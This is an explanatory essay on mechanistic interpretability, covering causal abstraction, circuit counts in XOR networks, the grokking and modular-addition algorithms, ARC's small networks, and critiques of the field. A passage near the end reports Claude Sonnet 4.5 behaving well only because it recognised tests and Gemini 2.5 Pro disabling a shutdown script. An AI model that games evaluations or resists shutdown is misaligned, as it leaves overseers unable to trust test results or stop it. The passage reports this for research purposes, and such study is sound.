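Computers have exact high-level descriptions, but this is weak evidence that neural networks do too. Engineers design computers so that programmers can ignore the transistors, but training only pushes a network to lower its loss. The network may do that without keeping a quantity like S separate from everything else.

Gas laws are exact for a different reason. The ideal gas law is

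PV = nRT

where P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. Halving the volume at a fixed temperature doubles the pressure, whatever the individual molecules are doing. Pressure is an average over a vast number of collisions, and random variation in an average of N independent quantities is roughly in proportion to 1/√N. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, so the variation is less than one part in a hundred billion.

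A larger error arises because the law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. These assumptions fail when a gas is highly compressed or close to turning into a liquid. The law also doesn't give the position of any molecule or the amount of heat needed to warm the gas by one degree. The classical theory of molecular motion explains a lot about thin gases but gets this amount of heat wrong. The philosopher James Woodward points out in *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023) that correcting this error requires quantum mechanics.

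### When further detail makes no difference

In *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018), Woodward introduced a general condition for when lower-level detail adds nothing, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Suppose the details and the higher-level variables both make a difference to some effect. The details are conditionally irrelevant if, once the higher-level variables are fixed, no change to the details that is compatible with those values would change the effect.

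If S is fixed at 9 in the adding network, the total is the same whether 9 came from 4 + 5 or from 1 + 8. The difference would matter if another part of the network multiplied a by b, because 4 × 5 is 20 and 1 × 8 is 8. Whether a detail matters can therefore depend on the question.

Woodward treats a theory's independence from lower-level detail as a matter of degree. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how water flows without mentioning molecules, but they include a number for the water's viscosity, or thickness, which depends on the molecules. Someone who has that number can ignore nearly everything else about the molecules. A theory of the parts can also need information from a higher level. Tumour growth, for example, depends partly on the stiffness of the surrounding tissue, so a theory of cancer that referred only to genes would be incomplete. Similarly, studying a circuit by itself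 may not be enough to explain what it does in a large network.

A description can meet this condition without being useful. For example, rule 0 meets it perfectly as a description of rule 110 if we only ask whether the pattern 01010 will appear again.

### When the map does the computing

A serious problem with causal abstraction is that its definition sets no limit on how complicated the map can be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, without such a limit, any algorithm for a task matches any neural network that performs the task, if five assumptions hold. The proof relies mainly on two of these. The activations in each layer must still determine what the input was, and for every possible output, each layer must have some activations that would produce it. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that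 the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

The adding network shows roughly why this is possible. Suppose the network never computes a + b. A complicated enough map could work out a, b and c from the activations, do the addition itself, and then produce activations that make the network output 12. The proposal would pass the test because the map, rather than the network, had computed S.

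Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They gave small language models sentences in which two people find something and one gives it to the other, whose name the model has to fill in. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate step, checking the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. In a separate experiment, untrained networks matched an algorithm for comparing pairs more than 80% of the time.

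Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised this problem for physical objects, arguing that on a loose enough definition, a physical system trivially counts as carrying out a computation. Many philosophers thought that requiring the right causes and effects would solve the problem. Sutter's result shows that this requirement isn't enough unless one also restricts the map.

### Many explanations of one small network

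Even with much simpler maps, several explanations can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, few enough to check every possible circuit. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

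They first looked for circuits that still computed XOR without the rest of the network, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of treating its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, and found an average of 535.8. They also worked in the other direction, taking two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, they found more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another because they involved different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

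As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then has less spare capacity. This offers some hope that language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, also have fewer interpretations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

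These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can do an exhaustive count on a large one. Some of the alternatives may also be correct at the same time, since a network can compute the same thing in two places. But the results show that passing the usual tests doesn't establish that an explanation is the only one.

### Stricter tests

The usual way to stop the map from doing all the computing is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. With rotations, the match in the largest language model Sutter tested became nearly perfect only by the end of training. It improved roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would expect if the map were finding something the network had learned. The restriction is only a partial solution, because rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may also have been doing some of the task.

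It is also unclear whether a rotation can reveal everything that a network stores. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a counterexample in a large language model for the kind of variable that these tests look for. But Róbert Csordás and others had found one in small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Those networks represented a symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's size, and no rotation separates the two. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for such cases strong. They call the choice between simple and complicated maps a dilemma, because researchers may miss something that the network does if they use simple maps, or find something that it doesn't do if they use complicated ones.

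One can also require the map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues fitted a flexible map using one set of names, and it failed on another set, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. This test is useful but not decisive, because flexible maps did work on new data in their other experiments.

Another check is to try the same kind of map on untrained networks. If it can match an algorithm to a network with random weights, then a high score is poor evidence that another network learned the algorithm in training. One could also penalize the map's complexity, as surprise accounting would, so that a map that did all the computing would score poorly. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers debated similar trade-offs for an older method, in which they trained a small program to read information out of a network's activations, and never agreed on how to balance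 accuracy against complexity.

For the XOR network, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network, including evidence that the parts it leaves out make no difference. They also question whether a network needs a single explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict the same results for every intervention someone cares about, that person can use either. The choice matters only when they imply different answers to a question, such as whether the network ever computes whether both inputs are 1.

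### Complete for which questions?

A high-level description is complete for a given set of questions if it meets four conditions. First, the questions can be stated using its variables. Second, in every case the questions cover, intervening on the system and then translating the result into high-level variables gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention in the description. Third, once the high-level variables are fixed, no remaining detail of the system can change the answers. Fourth, there is good reason to think that the computation is done by the system rather than by the map that translates its states into high-level variables. For example, a simple map might work on new inputs but fail on untrained networks.

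Rule 128 meets these conditions for questions about solid blocks in rule 146, which a computer can confirm by checking 512 patterns. A program meets them for questions about its results as long as the chip works as its designers intended. For a trained language model, researchers can test only a sample of the possible interventions, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the description is exact for the untested ones.

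## How far has understanding been built up from a network's parts?

Researchers have worked out in detail how some very small networks do their tasks. In language models, they have explained individual behaviours, usually only in part. How much progress this is depends on the standard used, and an explanation that satisfies some researchers can look unfinished to others.

### Addition as rotation

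The best-known success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which works out the algorithm a one-layer transformer uses to add numbers modulo 113, the same task that Freeborn's transformer learned after a long delay. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Judging by the layer sizes they give, it has a little over 200,000 weights.

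The network treats each number as an angle. Imagine a dial with 113 evenly spaced marks. To add 110 and 5, one turns the dial by 110 marks and then by another 5. That makes one full turn plus 2 marks, and 2 is the right answer. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines two angles with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

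Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets how far the dial turns for each unit. The network then scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right.

A single dial isn't enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. One of the network's dials turns 14 marks per unit, so an answer that is 8 too high is off by 8 × 14 = 112 marks. That is one mark short of a full turn, so the answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials, which turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

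The evidence for this account is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues found the five frequencies in the network's weights. Removing them reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The cosine formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and when they replaced those scores with ones calculated from the formula, the loss on new pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The part of the network that the formula leaves out therefore seems to have slightly harmed its performance.

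Knowing the algorithm also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance throughout training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The rotation method developed gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy improved suddenly later, as the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. Someone who looked only at the accuracy curve would have concluded that the network learned to add all at once.

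### Different methods for similar tasks

Networks learn different methods for modular addition. Researchers call the rotation method the Clock and one of the alternatives the Pizza. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can do the task without the Clock's trigonometric formulas.

An ordinary clock face can illustrate the Pizza. The method finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the face, rather than adding their angles, and then doubles the number that lies in that direction. For 9 + 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, or 2 o'clock, which is correct. For 11 + 3, the midpoint lies in the direction of 1, and doubling 1 gives 2, which is also correct. The method fails for 10 + 4 because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is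 the centre, which has no direction. A network that uses the Pizza therefore needs several dials, so that numbers opposite on one are not opposite on the others.

Researchers who have explained one network therefore can't assume that they have explained another with the same task and the same accuracy.

For several years, networks that multiply modulo a prime number looked much messier than networks that add. When researchers broke their activations down into waves, they found every frequency instead of the handful they had found for addition. Multiplication seemed to use a different algorithm that was harder to understand. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the extra frequencies to the analysis, which had arranged the numbers in an order that suits addition.

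In multiplication modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, since 3⁰, 3¹, 3², 3³, 3⁴ and 3⁵ leave remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. To multiply 4 by 5, one can therefore add their exponents, 4 and 5, to get 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ leaves the same remainder as 3³, which is 6. Multiplying directly gives 20, which also leaves a remainder of 6. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remained, and they could see that the network was adding exponents.

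This is encouraging because other networks that look disorderly may turn out to be orderly when examined in the right way. But here researchers could use number theory to choose which order to try. They have no comparable guide to how a language model might organise information about contract law.

### A network with ten weights

ARC has a stricter standard for explanations. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for efforts to understand networks fully. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and give the position of the second-largest. To explain such a network, ARC wants a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which means deducing it from the weights instead of running the network on random lists and counting the mistakes.

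The smallest of these networks has two neurons and reads lists of two numbers, so the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version by hand. If x is the latest number, and A′ and B′ are the neurons' previous values, the new values are

A = max(0, x − A′ + B′)
B = max(0, −x + A′ − B′)

Neurons A and B both start at 0. Given the list 5, 3, they become 5 and 0 after the first number, then 0 and 2 after the second. The score for the first position is A − B = −2, and the score for the second is B − A = 2. The network picks the second position, where the 3 is.

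The trained network does almost the same thing, but its weights don't balance perfectly, and it gets about one list in 13,000 wrong. The difference between its two scores has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers. The coefficients a₀ and a₁ are positive, and they change from one region of possible inputs to another, like the flat pieces of any ReLU network. There are six regions. In four of them the larger coefficient is always on the safe side, so the network can't go wrong. In the other two, the coefficients need to be equal, and they differ by about one part in 2,048. This leaves a thin wedge of lists that the network gets wrong, which ARC calculated to be about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. The measured error rate is very close to that. Getting an estimate as good from random lists would have taken tens of thousands of them.

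ARC then added up the surprise in its explanation:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient was larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients were nearly equal in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Each yes-or-no check counts as one bit. Each of the two matches to one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, because 2¹¹ = 2,048. The calculation gives nearly the exact error rate, so almost no surprise remains. ARC considers it plausible that training applied about 40 bits of optimisation, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. ARC did not measure the optimisation separately, so its claim to fully understand this network depends partly on that judgement.

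### From 32 weights to 432

Checking every region works for a network with ten weights, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC next studied a network with 32 weights, which takes lists of three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. To save work, ARC found approximate symmetries and treated similar regions together. Its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" understands the network, though it is less sure than it was about the smaller one. ARC also used the analysis to build a better version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%.

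The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads lists of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC gave up on checking regions and looked for features instead. Neurons 2 and 4 work almost independently of the rest. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the two neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 is set to the latest number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. If the list starts with 4, 9 and 7, their values are 0 and 4 after the first number, 4 and 5 after the second, and 9 and 0 after the third. So neuron 2 holds the largest earlier number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it.

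ARC worked out three more neurons in the same way. One subtracts the latest number from the largest so far, and the other two do the same but ignore one of the recent numbers. Ignoring a number is useful because, if that number is the largest, the second-largest becomes the maximum. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that ignores each of the ten numbers in turn, and it is right 99% of the time.

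However, most of the trained network is still unexplained. It has only 16 neurons, while the hand-built network needs 22, so it can't be a copy, though it may do the same job with a more compact design. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC hasn't matched them to anything in its own design. It also hasn't worked out the combined effect of the small inaccuracies in its account of the first five. ARC considers its explanation incomplete because it lacks an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy.

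ARC has challenged other researchers to find a mechanistic estimate for this network that is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. Nobody appears to have done so by late August 2026, when the *AlgZoo* post still presented the problem as open. Some readers have made progress on parts of the network. One found that four of its neurons closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula came from watching the network run, but meeting the challenge would require deducing such patterns from the weights.

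ARC's network of 432 weights is harder to explain than Nanda's network of 200,000, partly because Nanda's performs modular addition, which has a neat mathematical structure that the network could use. ARC also wants to explain more, including why its network is right 95.3% of the time and not 90% or 99%. Nanda's network hardly ever makes a mistake, so there was little error to account for.

ARC has done better with networks that haven't learned anything. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that estimates the average output of networks with wide layers and random weights by calculating how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. It gives better estimates than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. This is progress in predicting behaviour from structure, but a random network has no learned algorithm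 to discover, so the result is little evidence of how hard a trained network would be. The problem is much harder for current language models. ARC's executive director points out in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves one kind of randomly generated maths problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

### Why leftover errors spoil proofs

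Jason Gross and his colleagues found in an experiment that knowing how a network worked led to better compact proofs, which are short proofs that a network's accuracy is at least a certain level.

The part of a network that fits no pattern limits these proofs. Suppose an explanation predicts that the right answer will lead by 3 points, but it leaves out 100 small effects, each of which could raise or lower the lead by 0.1. A proof has to cover the case where all 100 lower the lead, for a total of 10 points, so it can't guarantee that the right answer wins. If the effects are independent and as likely to raise the lead as to lower it, they will mostly cancel out. Their total will be about 0.1 × √100 = 1 point, and the right answer will almost always win.

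As a network gets larger, the gap between the worst case and the typical case widens. Examining the small effects individually can narrow the gap, but it lengthens the proof. A long proof can therefore mean either that researchers have missed something about how the network works or that the network contains a lot of clutter with no simpler description.

### Circuits in language models

In 2022, researchers studied how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, Mary. The study was a landmark in research on language models, but the circuit the researchers found was very complicated for such a simple task. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, it contained over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or more than 1,500 channels in all. The researchers also did not try to explain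 the layers of neurons between the attention operations.

By late 2025, Gao and his colleagues at OpenAI could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They did this by training new models in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to few others. A person can often understand one of the resulting circuits completely in a day.

Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test of whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour. In such tests, researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages. If they average over sentences of the same kind, the replaced parts can still carry information, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Gao's team averaged over all kinds of text instead, which removes most of this help.

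Gao admits that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team built models meant to be readable, while the 2022 researchers studied an ordinary one. He guesses that extending the technique to existing models would be practical, perhaps by training a sparse model to match a small part of an ordinary one. Until someone does that, the results show that readable circuits can perform these tasks, but not that ordinary models contain them. Even in the sparse models, neurons chosen at random are much harder to interpret than the ones in the circuits.

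### Looking inside the largest models

For the largest models, researchers have had to accept weaker evidence. Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in March 2025, tracks how one feature influences another inside a model as it produces an answer. Gao sees it as giving up some rigour to work on the most advanced models. Researchers have used this kind of tool to discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model planning ahead without stating the plan in its output.

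In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a larger-scale pattern. They wanted to know which of a model's internal concepts it can talk about. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes as each input changes. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the score of the word "Paris" by 0.03, for example, the rate is 3. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens averages such effects on the model's eventual output over many contexts to find the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize".

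These concepts form what Gurnee and his colleagues call the J-space. They compare it to the global workspace in a theory of the human brain. According to that theory, a small part of what the brain processes becomes widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people can describe a plan to go shopping but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture.

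Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of the theory that inspired much of this work, note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the J-space lies in a band of layers in the middle of the model. They wrote their commentary while the research was under way, and the research changed partly in response to their questions, so they were more like reviewers than independent replicators. Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an open model and adds that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

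The J-space could be a useful guide to what a model is about to say or reason about. But if the comparison with the workspace is right, most of the model's processing happens outside the J-space. An average over contexts can also hide effects that vary. If an activation raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Knowing that a concept is available for reasoning doesn't reveal the steps of the reasoning, whereas Nanda's five frequencies did reveal the steps for addition.

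### The record of failures

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field has had more than enough time to prove its value. They list several methods that caused excitement and then disappointed.

Feature visualisation, which dates from 2015, generates pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron in an image-recognition network. Some resembled familiar things such as whiskers, but many were abstract, and the same neuron often responded to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. In 2020 researchers set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could hardly have shown what those layers had learned.

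In 2021 researchers found a similar illusion in a language model called BERT. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated one of its neurons and saw a convincing pattern. When they searched a different set of texts, another kind of sentence activated the neuron most strongly. A neuron can seem to stand for a single topic because the texts that researchers searched contained few of the other things that activate it.

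In 2023, after months of work, a DeepMind team found a group of parts, or circuit, in its language model Chinchilla that seemed to carry out a particular task. When the researchers changed the format of the task slightly, those parts did less well, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. Sparse autoencoders, another tool for studying a network's parts, did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

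Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". That is too harsh on the work on small networks, since the account of modular addition has passed demanding tests. Some of their examples are also only loosely related to circuits, such as saliency maps, which show which parts of a picture mattered but don't describe any steps inside the network. But the BERT and Chinchilla results are serious evidence against the mechanistic view for large models. In both cases, researchers found an apparent function for a part, but it held only for the data they had started with. Their article, from May 2025, also predates Gao's sparse models and the Jacobian lens, though neither has yet explained all of an ordinary language model.

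### Why DeepMind changed course

Nanda's team at DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would make almost any activation readable. The team judged progress by how accurately a few features reproduced the original activations. It improved this accuracy, but could not tell how much error was acceptable or what greater accuracy would let anyone do.

The team learned more when it tried to put the features to use. It had expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of text, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from models also went badly. Sparse autoencoders were good, however, at finding unexpected features, such as ones that indicate whether a model has any information about the person or place in a question. The team concluded that sparse autoencoders are useful for exploring, but that simpler methods usually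 work better when researchers already know what they are looking for.

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour in its existing tests fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The pattern could have contained something else that caused the misbehaviour, although Nanda's team doubts it. If removing the test awareness caused the rise, researchers solved an urgent problem with very little knowledge of how the model works.

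In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, which looked like an attempt to protect itself. The DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, and found that the model was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. Once they told it that the shutdown came first, it always complied.

Nanda's team suspects that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main things they do, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team thinks nearly all of interpretability's successes have come from the readable part. ARC's 432-weight network fits this description, with five neurons that are fairly easy to follow and eleven that mostly aren't. If large models are similar, researchers could keep finding real circuits for years without getting close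 to a complete explanation.

The team also doubts that very small models are a good place to start, since researchers may end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. ARC, by contrast, thinks the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so ARC argues that anyone who wants to understand them completely must first be able to understand its small networks. ARC has a point about complete understanding, because methods that fail on 432 weights are unlikely to succeed on billions. But a language model has far more than the small network's 16 neurons and may find the second-largest number in a tidier way, so understanding the small network might reveal little about how the large one does it.

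### Gao's reply

Gao thinks it is too early to give up. He cites the progress from the 2022 circuit to his team's much simpler ones, and he expects mechanistic understanding to be useful in ways that simpler methods aren't. He compares those methods to debugging a program by having it print messages, each of which gives a small and possibly misleading clue. He likens mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer watch the whole program as it runs and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also worries that a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning in a future system.

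Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests, which doesn't discourage Gao. However, researchers can't tell from a score of zero whether a method is slowly getting closer to passing or never will, so the case for progress depends on weaker tests. Gao also thinks few researchers want to adopt stricter tests, because they would probably have to work harder for results that look no more impressive than earlier ones. He would like the field to give more credit for rigour.

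Part of the disagreement is about what the research is for. The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports Nanda's team if the aim is to solve particular safety problems soon. It doesn't count for much against Gao, who wants to know how networks work in general and accepts that this will take longer.

### Circuits are abstractions too

The rotation algorithm describes a network with 200,000 weights using five frequencies and a few formulas. It leaves out nearly everything else about the network, so it is an abstraction by the usual definition. Every feature and circuit that researchers have described is also an abstraction. The mechanistic view and the abstraction view therefore both use high-level descriptions, but they differ in where the descriptions come from and how researchers check them.

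Nanda and colleagues found their algorithm by studying the weights and activations, then tested it by replacing parts of the network with the formula. The idea of language models as characters came from thinking about training text and watching chatbots behave. Only later did researchers look for the characters inside networks, using sparse autoencoders, a tool from mechanistic interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred approach also involves finding patterns in activations and changing them to see what happens. A pattern such as the "toxic persona" can count as evidence for either view, because it is a high-level description that researchers found inside the network and confirmed by intervening on it.

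The two views still disagree about how to treat what remains unexplained. A meteorologist can trust a forecast without knowing what any particular molecule is doing, but ARC won't say it fully understands its 432-weight network until it can also account for the other 11 neurons.

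## Is a large network too complex for a person to understand?

If ARC could not understand eleven neurons in a tiny network, it is natural to suspect that nobody will ever understand a system whose weights fill terabytes. People have given three main reasons for thinking so: the network may contain too much information, there may be no shortcut for working out its behaviour, or it may work in a way that makes no sense to people.

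### A terabyte of weights and a kilobyte of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that large networks are too big for a person to understand. They point out that a model's abilities are in its weights, which take up terabytes in today's advanced models. But the size of a file is only an upper limit on how much there is to explain. For example, a few formulas account for nearly everything that Nanda's modular-addition network does with its 200,000 weights.

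They then suppose that an explanation must be short enough for a person to work with, ideally using only short-term memory. They put this at less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, a billion times smaller than a terabyte. This limit is too strict, because people understand many things that take longer than a paragraph to explain. A medical student learns anatomy from a thick textbook and looks up what she forgets. But a 300-page book holds roughly 600 kilobytes of text, so a terabyte would fill about 1.7 million such books.

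Finally, they argue that if a paragraph could capture what a model does, the model could probably be far smaller and more efficient, and nobody would have needed such a complex system. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who made a similar point in a 2018 interview. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

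Hinton's remark is good evidence that such rules are hard to find, but weaker evidence that they don't exist. A network may need to be large to learn a rule that is short to state. Nanda's network, for example, was larger than its task required, since one line of code can add modulo 113. The case against short rules is stronger for language models, because companies would save a lot of money by replacing one with a short program, yet nobody has written such a program.

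### Understanding a telephone directory

Suppose a city's telephone directory lists a million people, and the telephone company assigned their seven-digit numbers at random. Each number takes log₂(10⁷), or about 23 bits, so the numbers alone take up 2.9 megabytes. Nobody can compress them further, because random numbers have no pattern.

Yet a single sentence is enough for anyone to understand the phone directory. It lists people alphabetically, with their numbers beside their names. Someone who knows this can look up any listed person's number. She can also predict what would go wrong if the printer shuffled the pages, and see why the book is little help in finding out who owns a given number. She doesn't know the numbers, but few people would deny that she understands how the directory works.

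The size argument is convincing about a network's contents, since nobody will ever hold in their head everything a language model has memorised. It is much weaker about how the network works, if a network works like a directory. But a directory's contents are easy to separate from the method for using it, because one looks up Adams in the same way as Young. A network keeps its facts and its methods in the same weights, and a method might itself turn out to be a long list.

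### Is arithmetic a method or a collection of tricks?

Arithmetic is a good test case because a short method exists. Schoolchildren learn to add the digits from right to left and carry. According to *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), language models instead use a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers or the answer. For example, one neuron that the paper classifies favours the answers "5", "005" and "05" most strongly.

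For example, when a network adds 226 and 68, one neuron might raise the probability of answers that end in 4, another might do so for answers between 280 and 300, and a third for multiples of 7. None of these neurons does the addition by itself, but 294 is the only answer that all three make more likely.

Some mistakes models make fit this account. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites findings that models good at ordinary addition did badly when the problems used unfamiliar symbols, and could give different answers to A + B and B + A. A model that had fully learned the school method should give the same answer in either order.

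*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that models use more than heuristics to do arithmetic. It reports that a wide range of models have separate groups of neurons for different digit positions, such as the units and the tens. It also cites earlier work in which researchers could read single digits from a model's activations, but not the value of the whole number. The dispute continues, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists studies on both sides.

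The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that favours answers ending in 4 looks like a trick on its own, but it might belong to a set of ten that together handle the units digit. In that case, one sentence could describe all ten. If the neurons have no such pattern, an explanation has to list them one by one, and even an explanation of how the model adds would be long. Few skills have a method as short as addition does, so an explanation of a model's knowledge of contract law would probably be at least as long.

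### When the quickest way to find out is to run it

*The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post from late 2022, argues from Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A system is irreducible if there is no way to predict its future state without working through every step that leads to it. The Earth's orbit is different, because an astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through all the positions in between.

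A well-known number puzzle behaves much like this. You start with a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until you reach 1. Starting from 27 takes 111 steps, and the highest number reached is 9,232. Nobody has found a formula that gives the number of steps for every starting number. But some facts about the process are easy to work out. Starting from 1,024, which is 2¹⁰, takes ten steps, and an odd number is always followed by an even one.

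The post's next premise is that an advanced AI system acting in the world will probably be irreducible too. It bases this on an ecology paper by Beckage and others, which gives three reasons why ecosystems are hard to predict: nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter, species affect one another in complicated ways, and living things create new niches. According to the post, all three reasons apply to advanced AI.

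This argument relies on an analogy and could fail. One commenter objected that it treats predictability as all or nothing, when predictability comes in degrees. Simplified models work well in new conditions in chemistry but badly in ecology, and the commenter thought it was hard to know in advance whether neural networks would be more like chemistry or ecology.

The post concludes from these premises that the most efficient way to predict what an AI will do is to run it in its exact environment, and that no shortcut based on its internal data exists. Several commenters accepted this for detailed predictions but not for coarse ones. Suppose someone looks inside a chess program and finds that it searches ahead through possible moves and gives the highest value to winning positions. She could guess that it plays well without watching a game.

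Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe how CLIP, a network that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary testing would not have led anyone to expect this. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures and to writing. This finding makes the mistake easy to explain and lets people predict similar ones with objects and labels that nobody has tried.

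According to the post, coarse predictions are possible but limited in scope. Ecologists can roughly predict the mix of species in a forest, but often not which tree will fill a particular gap. They also can't rely on averages as much as physicists do with a gas, because interactions between neighbouring plants matter. Irreducibility therefore prevents shortcuts to answering some questions but not others, just as rule 110 has no general shortcut but does have exact coarse-grainings. Whether a model will ever deceive its users could be either kind of question.

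Running a language model on one prompt is a quick way to see what it does, but people want to know how it will behave in situations that haven't come up yet, some of which could be dangerous. A commenter asked how an experiment could show whether a model was deceptive without giving it a chance to act on the deception. If running the system is the only sure way to learn what it will do, even partial evidence from its internals is valuable.

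Irreducibility also limits prediction more than understanding. Beckage and his colleagues note that ecologists can often explain an event afterwards by tracing the chain of causes, even if they could never have predicted it. Someone might understand an AI system's past behaviour in the same way.

The post cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from its neurons up, as a warning, and attributes its failure to irreducibility. Another commenter, who had worked in neuroscience, thought mismanagement and overoptimistic goals were a plausible explanation. Networks are also much easier to study than brains, since researchers can record everything inside them and repeat an experiment on identical copies. These advantages weaken the comparison, but they wouldn't make an irreducible network reducible.

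### From basic laws to the whole

The physicist Philip Anderson made a related point in his 1972 article *More Is Different*. Even if everything obeys a few basic laws, knowing them doesn't enable anyone to work out what the world is like. Large collections of particles behave in new ways, and scientists need new concepts to describe them.

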